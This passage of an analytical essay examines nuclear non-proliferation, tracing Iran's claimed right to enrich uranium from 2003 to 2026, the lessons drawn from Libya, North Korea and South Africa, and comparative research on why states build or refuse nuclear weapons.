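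In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the United States, Britain and France began bombing his troops under a UN resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. Nuclear weapons would not have prevented the uprising, but they might well have deterred the foreign airstrikes. The United States and Britain had negotiated his disarmament and then helped to overthrow him, although they had never promised to keep him in power.

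Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. North Korean state media later cited Iraq as well, and in 2018 North Korea angrily rejected an American suggestion that it follow the Libyan model. North Korea can now also cite the invasion of Ukraine.

These cases have probably made it harder to persuade North Korea to disarm, and in 2022 it passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible. But they did not cause North Korea to build the bomb. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, eleven months before Libya's deal, and first tested a bomb in 2006, when Gaddafi was still enjoying the rewards of giving up his programme.

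North Korea's government has survived, though under severe sanctions and isolation. The bomb may have contributed less to its survival than the country's leaders suggest, because nobody invaded in the half-century before North Korea had one. Even without the bomb, an attacker would have had to accept the shelling of Seoul and perhaps another war with China.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It dismantled its six bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and publicly disclosed them in 1993, and no foreign power has attacked it since.

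South Africa disarmed because the danger it faced had shrunk. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and President F.W. de Klerk wanted to end his country's isolation. Many people suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the bombs to a black one, as Patil told the Indian parliament in 1995. South Africa kept much of the bomb uranium, under inspection, and its new government soon helped lead the talks that made the NPT permanent. Its experience is reassuring for a state with no powerful enemy, but Ukraine could learn very little from it.

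### How much these cases prove

More than 180 countries belong to the NPT without nuclear weapons, and most have never faced an invasion as members. Ukraine and Libya get more attention because their cases ended so badly, but they are a poor basis for concluding that states should refuse such bargains and build the weapon. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999, a year after India's nuclear tests.

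These attacks were limited, however, and no foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear state. A leader with a powerful enemy will care more about that fact than about the peaceful record of countries with no such enemy. American and Israeli strikes on Iran, an NPT member without a bomb, have given such leaders another reason to want one.

For such a leader, the most useful comparison is with other threatened states that gave up a weapon or the option of one. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American troops on their soil and did well. Ukraine and Libya had no such protection. Taiwan later lost its American defence treaty, and China still threatens to take the island by force but has not attacked.

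## Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium, 2003–2026

Iran was among the first countries to sign the NPT in 1968, accepting the non-nuclear status that India was refusing. It has never asked for a higher status. Its dispute with the United States is about what a non-nuclear state may do, above all whether it may enrich uranium on its own soil. The dispute began in 2002, when the world learned of Iran's secret nuclear programme, and has since helped cause two wars.

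### What Article IV allows

Article IV of the NPT refers to an "inalienable right" to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Iran argues that producing nuclear energy includes producing the fuel. It repeated this claim in a paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference, dated 19 March, three weeks into its war with the United States and Israel. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Iran's paper cites the final documents of three earlier conferences, and that Iran claims the right applies "without any condition or discrimination". The treaty's non-aligned members also hold that each country may choose its own fuel policy, but add that it must respect its obligations.

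American officials have given two main answers to Iran's claim. Ford (2009), in *Obama’s chance to set things straight on Nuclear Technology Rights*, argues that the right covers nuclear energy itself, not every technology that might help to produce it. Speaking for the United States at the NPT's 2005 conference, Ford had also argued that the right depends on compliance with Articles I and II, so a non-nuclear state that works on weapons loses it. Belyea (2013), in *Stalled Iran Nuclear Talks Highlight Divergent Interpretation*, adds that the UN Charter overrides other treaties, which would let the Security Council restrict a right that the NPT does not restrict. Starting in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

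The negotiating record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty favours Iran on whether members may enrich uranium. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, reports that American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that the treaty did not prohibit enriching or stockpiling uranium under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for thirty years, so he had no obvious reason to help Iran's case. But he points out that the negotiators rejected amendments that would have stated a right to fuel technology. A member may therefore enrich, but other countries do not have to help it, and they need not presume that its plants are peaceful if it hides them from inspectors.

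Iran hid nuclear activities from the IAEA, which confirmed this in 2003, and the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. These were good reasons to restrict Iranian enrichment, but the NPT has no rule for when a violator regains its ordinary rights, so it is unclear how long the restrictions should last. The treaty defines only two ranks, nuclear and non-nuclear states, and permanent restrictions would put Iran in a third, below the other non-nuclear states.

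Iranian officials often compare their country with Japan and Brazil, which both enrich uranium as NPT members without nuclear weapons. Critics such as Iran Watch, in *Iran Has No 'Inalienable' Right to Uranium Enrichment*, reply that many countries run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium. Both comparisons are accurate. But Japan opened its plants to inspectors, which Iran did not, and Iran's only nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel, so Iran has had little commercial need to enrich its own. The United States, however, has not opposed enrichment everywhere. In April 2025 its energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested that the United States might help Saudi Arabia enrich uranium. That troubled consistent opponents of enrichment, including Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*. South Korea had made a similar complaint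 about Japan in 1975.

### Two suspensions, 2003–2005

Iran first agreed to suspend enrichment in 2003, in a deal with Britain, France and Germany. According to Acton (2026), in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past*, the two sides understood the deal differently. Iran thought it could go on making uranium hexafluoride gas and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, as long as it did not enrich the gas. The Europeans thought Iran had promised to stop that work too. The deal collapsed in less than a year.

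A second agreement, in 2004, defined the suspension more carefully but left the final settlement vague. Iran promised to negotiate "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took this to mean that Iran would permanently give up enrichment. Iran disagreed, and the deal broke down in 2005. The following year Iran began to enrich uranium.

Acton blames the vague wording, which made both deals fragile. But clearer wording in 2004 would probably have prevented any deal, because the Europeans wanted Iran to end enrichment permanently and Iran was offering only to pause it.

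President George W. Bush made a more general offer in February 2004, when he proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Some governments suspected him of trying to take away a right they already had. He was asking them to depend permanently on foreign suppliers that would keep their own plants.

### The 2015 agreement

Talks stalled over the same question in November 2013. Iran insisted that it had a right to enrich, and the United States denied that such a right existed. The negotiators ended the deadlock by leaving the question undecided and bargaining over quantities.

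In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for a power reactor, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in the form of hexafluoride. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type. It also shipped most of its existing enriched uranium to Russia and accepted closer inspection than other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced. In return, the other governments lifted most nuclear-related sanctions.

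While these limits lasted, Iran ranked below Japan and Brazil. But Iranians still ran the plants, Iran could make some fuel, and the agreement said Iran would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear member. Iran therefore accepted a lower rank and a good deal of outside control because both would end.

President Donald Trump disliked the expiry dates that had made the agreement acceptable to Iran, and in May 2018 he withdrew from it and restored American sanctions. Three months earlier, according to Acton, Trump's director of national intelligence had publicly said that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to bomb grade and far above what its reactors used. Pandey describes this as both a protest and a negotiating tactic. By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9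 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

### Zero enrichment and the strikes of June 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and reopened talks. His officials sent mixed signals at first but later demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether. As a compromise, mediators suggested that Iran and its Arab neighbours jointly own an enrichment company. Iran was willing to discuss this if the plant was in Iran, but the United States did not want it there.

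The location mattered because Iran had already tried owning part of a foreign plant. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company, but Iran received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Unlike Mao, who had refused joint ownership of a radio station in China, Iran was prepared to share ownership, but it wanted physical access to the enrichment machines.

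On 13 June 2025, days before another round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. The United States joined in and bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The strikes stopped Iranian enrichment. But important materials and technology survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran then barred IAEA inspectors from the bombed sites, in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Israeli research institute INSS (2025) reports that inspectors made 12 visits to other Iranian sites over the following months. That autumn, IAEA head Rafael Grossi saw no sign of renewed enrichment and thought Iran wanted to stay in the NPT.

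The United States did not soften its demands after the strikes. In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that the American terms amounted to surrender, according to Iran International's *America seeks dictation not real talks, Iran’s Foreign Minister says* (2025).

### The last offer before the war

When American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026, the Americans wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand its enriched uranium to the United States and accept terms that never expired, as Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) report in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*. Iran refused and offered instead to limit enrichment to 1.5 per cent, pause it for some years, or carry it out through an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran. American officials said they might let Iran enrich a little uranium for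 its research reactor in Tehran, so even the demand for zero enrichment may have been negotiable.

In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Davenport (2026) reports a different description of the Iranian proposal, from officials who knew its contents. After a pause of several years, Iran would enrich uranium to as much as 20 per cent to fuel research reactors it planned to build. It would use up to 30 cascades, or linked chains, of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges. Thirty cascades of the usual size, about 170 machines each, would contain some 5,000 centrifuges, roughly as many as Iran had in 2015 but several times more productive. Iran would not build up a stock of enriched gas, and it offered to dilute its 60 per cent uranium. The two descriptions may refer to alternative proposals.

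Either version was a concession, because Iran was now offering to freeze enrichment for several years. Shortly before the talks, CFR's *Iran regime attempts creative negotiating stance* had listed "no freeze on enrichment" among Iran's red lines. Davenport thinks the American team was incompetent, but she accepts that the proposal was too loose to effectively block Iran from building a bomb. She also thinks it was only an opening offer.

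The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. By his account, the Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity", and he concluded that all they wanted was to enrich. His inference was reasonable but far from certain, because Iran had practical reasons to refuse the fuel as well as wounded pride. American fuel would have required a formal cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, and the promise would have come from a president who had abandoned one nuclear deal and bombed Iran during negotiations for another. Iran had also had trouble buying fuel for the Tehran reactor.

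Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, reported substantial progress, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His director of national intelligence told Congress in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants since the previous June.

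### The Islamabad memorandum

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports five days later. More than 21 hours of talks in Islamabad that month did not change either side's position on enrichment.

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum that Pakistan had helped to negotiate. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) shows how little it settled about the nuclear programme:

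- Iran repeated its promise not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two governments would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision.
- They would "discuss the issue of enrichment" and try to reach a final deal within 60 days, which they could extend.
- Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

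The benefits for Iran were more definite. The United States would start lifting its blockade at once, allow Iranian oil exports and make frozen Iranian funds available. Under paragraph 13, negotiations on the final deal would begin only after the two sides had started to carry out these and other early steps. Baruch and Gromyko had disagreed over the order of steps in 1946, and this time the weaker side secured terms that put most of what it wanted first. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* complained that Iran would get the economic benefits without having to send its uranium abroad.

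Acton warned the next day that the memorandum repeated the faults of 2003 and 2004. It did not define the current state of the nuclear programme, so Iran might claim that digging out buried uranium was only a clean-up. Nor did it specify whether Iran would eventually be allowed to enrich. Each government told its public what people there wanted to hear. Days before the signing, Iran's official news agency said the talks would emphasise Iran's right to enrich and to keep its material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. But Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Trump had promised him that the material would leave Iran.

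The gap on enrichment had narrowed. Trump suggested in an interview that he would accept a 15-year suspension instead of a permanent ban, and Iran was open to a shorter one, as Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. By June 2026, the two sides were arguing over duration, as they had before 2015. They also disagreed about whether the diluted uranium would stay in Iran.

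They never got far enough to settle either point. About two weeks after the signing, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back. On 7 July Araghchi cited paragraph 13 and said that talks on a final deal would not begin while American threats continued. The 60 days ended on 17 August.

### Terms for talks, autumn 2026

Iran has since used its membership of the NPT as a bargaining tool. In March Iranian media had reported a bill to leave the treaty. In September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the country had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He said that Iran still observed Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but that "we do not know what will happen in the future".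 The threat to leave is useful to Iran only while it remains a member, and leaving would also weaken its legal case, which rests on the same treaty.

In October US Vice-President JD Vance asked Iran to do "something meaningful on their enrichment capacity". Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether he had dropped the demand for zero enrichment or was describing a first step. By early November Iran was reportedly studying the mediators' nuclear proposals, and Washington now wanted nuclear concessions at the start. But on 11 November RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Rezaei had again ruled out sending the uranium abroad. The next day Trump said he did not need a deal.

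Nobody outside Iran can now be sure where all the uranium is. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic in a report of 13 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the agency asked for design details of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked and have not seen it since.

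At a conference in Doha on 5 December, Araghchi referred to seven demands as the basis for resuming talks and reopening the Strait of Hormuz (Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026)). He also said that Iran's demands were those in the June memorandum. In an interview published the next day, he said that Iran did not trust the United States, and that Washington could either meet the seven demands or take smaller steps to build confidence before the two sides discussed the demands in detail (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has suggested that Iran restore free passage through the strait in exchange for keeping limited enrichment for civilian use.

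### Equality, a weapons option or distrust?

If Iran's demand comes from a desire for equality, we should expect its government to refuse rules that single it out, unless they are temporary, and to object much less to strict rules that bind everyone. Most of what Iran has done fits this prediction. It would not give up enrichment permanently in 2005 or 2026, and in 2015 it accepted limits that no other member faced, with a promise that it would later be treated like the others. Its appeal to dignity when it refused free fuel also fits, though governments often appeal to dignity when they have other motives.

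A government that wanted to keep a weapons option would have given nearly the same answers. It could accept a pause, because its engineers would still know how to build centrifuges, but it would resist dismantling its plants for good. In an article that Dahl quotes in *Q&A*, Gary Samore, a former adviser to President Obama, wrote that the right to enrich had become shorthand for whether Iran could keep a weapons option under safeguards.

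Hedging, or keeping the option to build a bomb, explains some of Iran's conduct that a demand for equality does not. Japan and Brazil do not hold hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so Iran did not need such a stockpile to be their equal. Even if Iran made the material mainly to bargain with, it was valuable only because it was close to weapons grade. After Gaddafi's fall, Iran's leaders also had reason to want the option of a bomb for their own safety. Still, a government in a hurry to build one would not have sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, or offered to dilute the rest in 2026. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

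Iran's behaviour changed after Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, as we would expect if the withdrawal made it distrust the United States. Iran let its uranium leave the country in 2015 but refuses to now. It also wants sanctions relief and an end to the blockade before it negotiates over enrichment. The attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, both during talks, can only have strengthened this distrust. But the withdrawal cannot explain why Iran refused to end enrichment in 2005.

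Most likely, distrust has led Iran to demand more in exchange for limits on enrichment, while its refusal to stop enriching permanently comes from some mixture of wanting equal status and wanting to keep a weapons option. The two accounts of the February offer suggest different balances between these motives. A plant that enriched to 1.5 per cent would have been nearly useless for weapons or for most reactors, so Iran would have wanted it mainly to establish its right to enrich. Five thousand advanced centrifuges would have given Iran a serious weapons option.

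An offer of shared enrichment might show whether Iran mainly wants equality or a weapons option. If every state in the region, including Saudi Arabia, permanently gave up national enrichment and bought fuel from a plant they owned together, Iran would rank no lower than its non-nuclear neighbours. A government that cared mainly about equality could accept that, but one that wanted a weapons option could cite Israel's nuclear weapons as a good excuse to refuse.

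## What comparative research says about refusal, 1996–2026

Brazil stayed out of the NPT for thirty years but never built a bomb. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) quote Brazil's navy minister of the early 1980s, who said building one "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats. A government can therefore refuse an unequal treaty without wanting the weapon it forbids. Most comparative research is only about who builds nuclear weapons, so it bears on refusal indirectly. But it can help separate motives that are hard to tell apart in any one country's history.

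### Three reasons to build a bomb

In the mid-1990s most American officials and scholars thought that states built nuclear weapons when they faced a serious military threat that they could not meet in another way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, called this the security model and argued that it was dangerously inadequate. He set out two alternatives:

- **Domestic politics.** Scientists, officers and politicians want the bomb because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and a foreign threat gives them an excuse.
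- **Norms.** Leaders build or renounce the bomb according to their idea of how a modern, respectable state behaves. Sagan compared nuclear weapons to national airlines, which some poor countries run mainly because their leaders think a proper country should have one.

The models predict different things. If security matters most, each new nuclear state would push its rivals to build a bomb or find a nuclear protector, and a country would disarm when the danger passed. If domestic politics matters most, policy would change when a different coalition took power, regardless of events abroad. If norms matter most, governments would do whatever currently earns respect, and the nuclear powers' promise to disarm would influence them, whereas under the security model it would matter little.

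Sagan thought the evidence for the security model was weaker than it looked. Leaders nearly always say they acted to protect the nation, and a historian who already knows that a country built a bomb can usually find a threat that came first. France was his main example. Several other European countries had the industry to build a bomb, feared the Soviet Union and had reason to doubt American protection, but only France built one in response. The goal of its 1951 nuclear plan was to ensure that France would still be "an important country" in ten years.

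South Africa's government said it had armed itself against Soviet and Cuban forces. But its researchers began work in 1971, four years before Cuban troops intervened in Angola, and their first device was too big for an aircraft to carry. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. New civilian governments in Argentina and Brazil abandoned their nuclear programmes with support from banks and exporters who wanted access to world markets, even though defeat by nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 should have made a bomb more attractive to Argentina.

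India was Sagan's best case for the domestic politics explanation. It did not start a crash programme after China's test in 1964. When Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 explosion, she consulted a few advisers and scientists, and reportedly told her defence minister only ten days beforehand. The country was in recession and the government was breaking a rail strike. Her support in the polls rose by a third in the month after the test, which shows that the test was popular but doesn't prove that she ordered it for that reason. Sagan also argued that India had never consistently sought a nuclear guarantee, but L.K. Jha's secret note of 1967 suggests that it tried harder than he thought.

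Sagan used Ukraine to illustrate his norms model. Support for keeping nuclear weapons rose in polls there from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993, yet parliament voted overwhelmingly to join the NPT in 1994. Sagan accepted that Western money and economic pressure were important, but argued that the treaty had also changed what brought a country prestige. Nuclear weapons had placed France among a few great powers in 1960, but would have placed Ukraine in the company of North Korea and Iraq. If he is right, accepting a lower legal rank can sometimes raise a country's standing.

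Farago (2025) compares several countries' decisions in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and concludes that models based on domestic politics or norms cannot replace the security model, because security concerns shape both. This is plausible for Iran and Korea, but it makes the security model hard to disprove, because almost any motive, including pride, can be redescribed as a concern for security.

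### Leaders who feel both fear and pride

Danger and national pride are not enough to make a government want the bomb, since many governments have had both without wanting it. Hymans (2006), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, looked for differences between individual leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. He used their speeches to judge whether they saw a particular foreign country as an enemy and whether they thought their own nation was at least its equal.

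Hymans found that the leaders with definite ambitions to build the bomb were "oppositional nationalists", who feared an enemy and were proud enough to think their country should face it alone. Fearful leaders who lacked that pride were more likely to seek a protector. Proud leaders who did not fear an enemy might reject the NPT and build an independent nuclear industry without wanting a weapon, which is roughly how Hymans explains Argentina.

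This theory distinguishes refusing a treaty from building a bomb better than most theories do. It also implies that a new leader might respond differently to the same offer. Debs and Monteiro object that a leader's sense of threat must come at least partly from real enemies and allies, so they prefer to study those directly. Speeches are also uncertain evidence of what leaders believe, as Azim Husain's private comments on India's public arguments show.

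### Who can afford to refuse

Debs and Monteiro revised the security explanation to centre on how other states react. In their theory, a country needs both willingness and opportunity to get the bomb. It is willing if the added security would be worth the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity if its enemies would consider attacking the programme worse than living with the bomb it produces.

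Military strength and allies each affect both conditions. A strong country needs a bomb less than a weak one does, but attacking it to stop its programme would bring heavier losses. A powerful ally reduces the need for a bomb but protects the programme from attack. Debs and Monteiro conclude that countries have acquired nuclear weapons only when they faced a serious threat and either were strong compared with their enemies or had a powerful ally that they did not trust to protect all their interests. They find that no weak country without such an ally has succeeded. Iraq and Libya tried and failed, and the attacks on Iran fit the same pattern.

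The theory also predicts which offers will work. Threatening to abandon an ally should stop it from building a bomb only if it would be too weak to keep building without the alliance. A stronger ally must be offered more protection, such as troops or firmer promises. South Korea and Taiwan fit this well. France fits less well, because it was much weaker than the Soviet Union and built a bomb anyway, probably because American forces in West Germany shielded it regardless of what Washington promised.

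Miller raises a harder problem with an earlier version of the theory, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). By its logic, West Germany should have had no interest in a bomb, because the United States shared its fear of the Soviet Union and kept hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany. Gerzhoy argues that West Germany was interested because no ally can be sure a guarantee will last. He thinks American threats made it give way, and that such threats work only on an ally that depends heavily on protection.

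Miller asks how much reassurance must accompany the threats. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived after Johnson dropped the multilateral force, even though the American troops stayed. This suggests the West Germans also wanted some share in control.

### What the numbers show

Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so statisticians usually treat each country in each year as a separate observation. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) covered 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They used hazard models to estimate separately the chance that a country would explore the idea of a bomb, pursue one or acquire one in a given year, if it had not already done so. Countries with long-running rivals or frequent military disputes were more likely to take these steps, while those with a great-power ally were less likely. Rising income increased the chance in poor countries, which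 were gaining the necessary industry, but reduced it in rich ones.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) distinguished between starting a weapons programme and possessing weapons. Security concerns helped explain both. Technical capacity mattered for starting a programme, while economic capacity and domestic politics mattered for possessing weapons. These studies consistently find that danger matters, but they measure it through disputes and rivalries. They have no equally good measure of resentment at a lower rank, so their results cannot rule out resentment as a cause.

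Studies of whether an ally's protection discourages states from seeking nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found that security guarantees significantly reduced the chance that a country would seek them. Dan Reiter (2014) found that stationing American nuclear weapons on an ally's territory reduced that chance, but stationing troops had no clear effect. However, Debs and Monteiro argue that fear of American troop withdrawals was a crucial reason for the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes of the 1970s.

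Both results could be right. The United States sends troops to the allies in most danger, which are also the most likely to want a bomb, so a simple comparison with safer countries would make the troops appear ineffective. Withdrawing troops from a country that has relied on them for twenty years is different because it shows the ally that American policy has changed.

Debs and Monteiro also contrast Reiter's finding on nuclear weapons with that of Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, who found little evidence that the United States deployed the weapons abroad to prevent proliferation. The two findings are largely compatible, because the weapons could have reassured allies even if American generals had put them there to fight the Soviet army.

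All these estimates depend on a few countries and on judgements about when each country's programme began. Moving the start of one programme by several years, or leaving out West Germany, as many datasets do, can change the results noticeably.

### The countries that never start

Sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs despite them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that this record is misleading because it omits countries that expected punishment and never started a programme.

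Suppose ten countries want a nuclear weapon. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and they drop the idea because they expect to lose both if they pursue it. The other two have little to lose, so they start a program and continue it under sanctions. Anyone who studies only the sanctioned countries will find that sanctions failed both times, even though the threat of sanctions stopped the other eight.

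Miller tested this idea with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions. Countries had little reason to expect consistent punishment until the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions much more likely. After that, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes, and the governments that still started them were mostly isolated ones. Sanctions seldom stopped a programme that had already begun.

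Arguments about why countries did not build a bomb are easy to abuse, since almost any theory fits that outcome. Miller's is better than most because it predicts when the change should come and which countries should respond. But in the 1970s many more countries also joined the NPT, and the main exporters began to coordinate their rules. The journal article *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapon when suppliers act as a cartel. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of American threats from the effect of restricted supply.

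Miller's argument may also explain why West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan showed interest in a bomb before backing down. Their interest began before the United States had a reputation for punishing such programmes, though some may have hoped to keep their work secret or trade it for better protection.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure how much governments dislike subordinate status. China, France and India refused openly because they could survive the consequences. A weaker government that disliked the status just as much might have signed at once and left little evidence of its objections. The record of who signed therefore understates resentment, just as the list of sanctions imposed understates the effect of threats.

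### A bargain enforced by two rivals

The threats were more convincing when Washington and Moscow worked together. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT combined a cartel with a general bargain. The superpowers agreed to coerce countries that might otherwise build a bomb, so neither had to carry the whole burden or see the other's allies get nuclear weapons. This was feasible only because most countries complied voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned to cooperate after finding early on that allies with their own bombs were much harder to manage.

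They found support for this in the treaty's negotiation and in a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply, and concluded that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke had been more doubtful. In their data, NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but the treaty had not reduced proliferation in the world as a whole. Countries that don't want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one, so a lower rate of weapons programmes among members doesn't prove that the treaty restrained them.

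In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of why the superpowers colluded. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb, and to the superpowers reaching a point where each could destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, draws out Coe and Vaynman's claim that governments would give up the bomb more readily if they expected the great powers to stop their neighbours from getting one too. This claim matters more for refusal, and it fits South Korea's complaint about Japan and India's objection to ranking below China.

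Such a bargain also depends on what members see others doing. Kaplow (2014) argues that governments judge from a treaty's record how well it is likely to work, and that this should matter most where each member's restraint depends on everyone else's. The record may now be getting worse. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns of an arms race between the United States, China and Russia that would undermine the cooperation behind the NPT.

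### When a club closes

Rohan Mukherjee has the most direct theory of why a rising country refuses a lower rank. He assumes that such countries want the great powers to recognise them as equals, as well as wealth and security. In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he explains that their cooperation depends on an institution's openness, meaning how easily a newcomer can join its leaders, and its fairness, meaning whether the rules treat the newcomer as they treat the great powers. The International Monetary Fund is relatively open because votes depend partly on economic weight, while the UN Security Council is closed to new permanent members.

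Mukherjee followed one country at a time and examined whether its behaviour changed when an institution changed. He studied the United States and the laws of naval war in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the world wars, and India and nuclear weapons. This method holds the country's culture and the subject of the negotiations roughly constant, though other factors, such as military danger, still vary.

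Japan is a useful comparison because it accepted an inferior position and later rejected it. In 1922 it agreed by treaty to have three battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. In 1934, after failing to win equality, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Mukherjee could study the 1922 decision closely because American codebreakers had deciphered and translated the Japanese delegates' secret cables.

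Mukherjee's chapter *India and the International Order of the Cold War* (2022) covers the talks that created the IAEA in the 1950s and the disarmament negotiations of the 1960s. India supported nonproliferation while it had symbolic equality with the great powers and could still hope to join them. India changed course when the superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which fixed the number of recognised nuclear states for 25 years. Mukherjee argues that this exclusion led India to reject the treaty and later to test a nuclear device.

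The argument about India's rejection of the treaty is strong, because the same government had supported equal restrictions. The argument about its nuclear test is weaker, because India's scientists began studying underground explosions in 1964, before a draft treaty existed, and India's wish for equality is very hard to separate from its fear of China.

Mukherjee thinks China today cooperates with institutions in which it is already a leader, such as the Security Council and the NPT. It tries to reform those that are only partly open or fair, including the IMF and the World Bank, and challenges those on human rights. He doesn't think the great powers can solve the problem simply by admitting everyone, because status is "a scarce good" and membership loses its prestige as a club grows.

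### When payment makes a deal worse

Experiments can separate the effect of an offer's terms from other influences on a government's answer. In 2009 and 2010, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues published studies that combined surveys of Iranians with experiments. The studies tested whether some people had come to treat the nuclear programme as a sacred value, something they would not trade for any material benefit.

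The researchers presented different versions of a deal in which Iran would give up the programme, some with added economic rewards or penalties. These additions made the relatively small minority who treated nuclear energy as sacred angrier and more opposed to the deal, even though the rewards made it materially better for Iran. The effect appeared for nuclear energy but not for nuclear weapons.

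This last result matches the position of Iran's government, which defends enrichment but disavows nuclear weapons, and it makes Iran's refusal of free American fuel in 2026 a little less surprising. But the survey respondents were judging a hypothetical deal and were not responsible for the economy. Iran's government did accept such a trade in 2015.

An earlier study of Israelis and Palestinians by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) suggests a way around the problem. People who held a sacred value reacted badly to offers of money, but less badly when the other side also made a painful symbolic concession. A nuclear equivalent might be to recognize a right that a country agrees not to use for some years.

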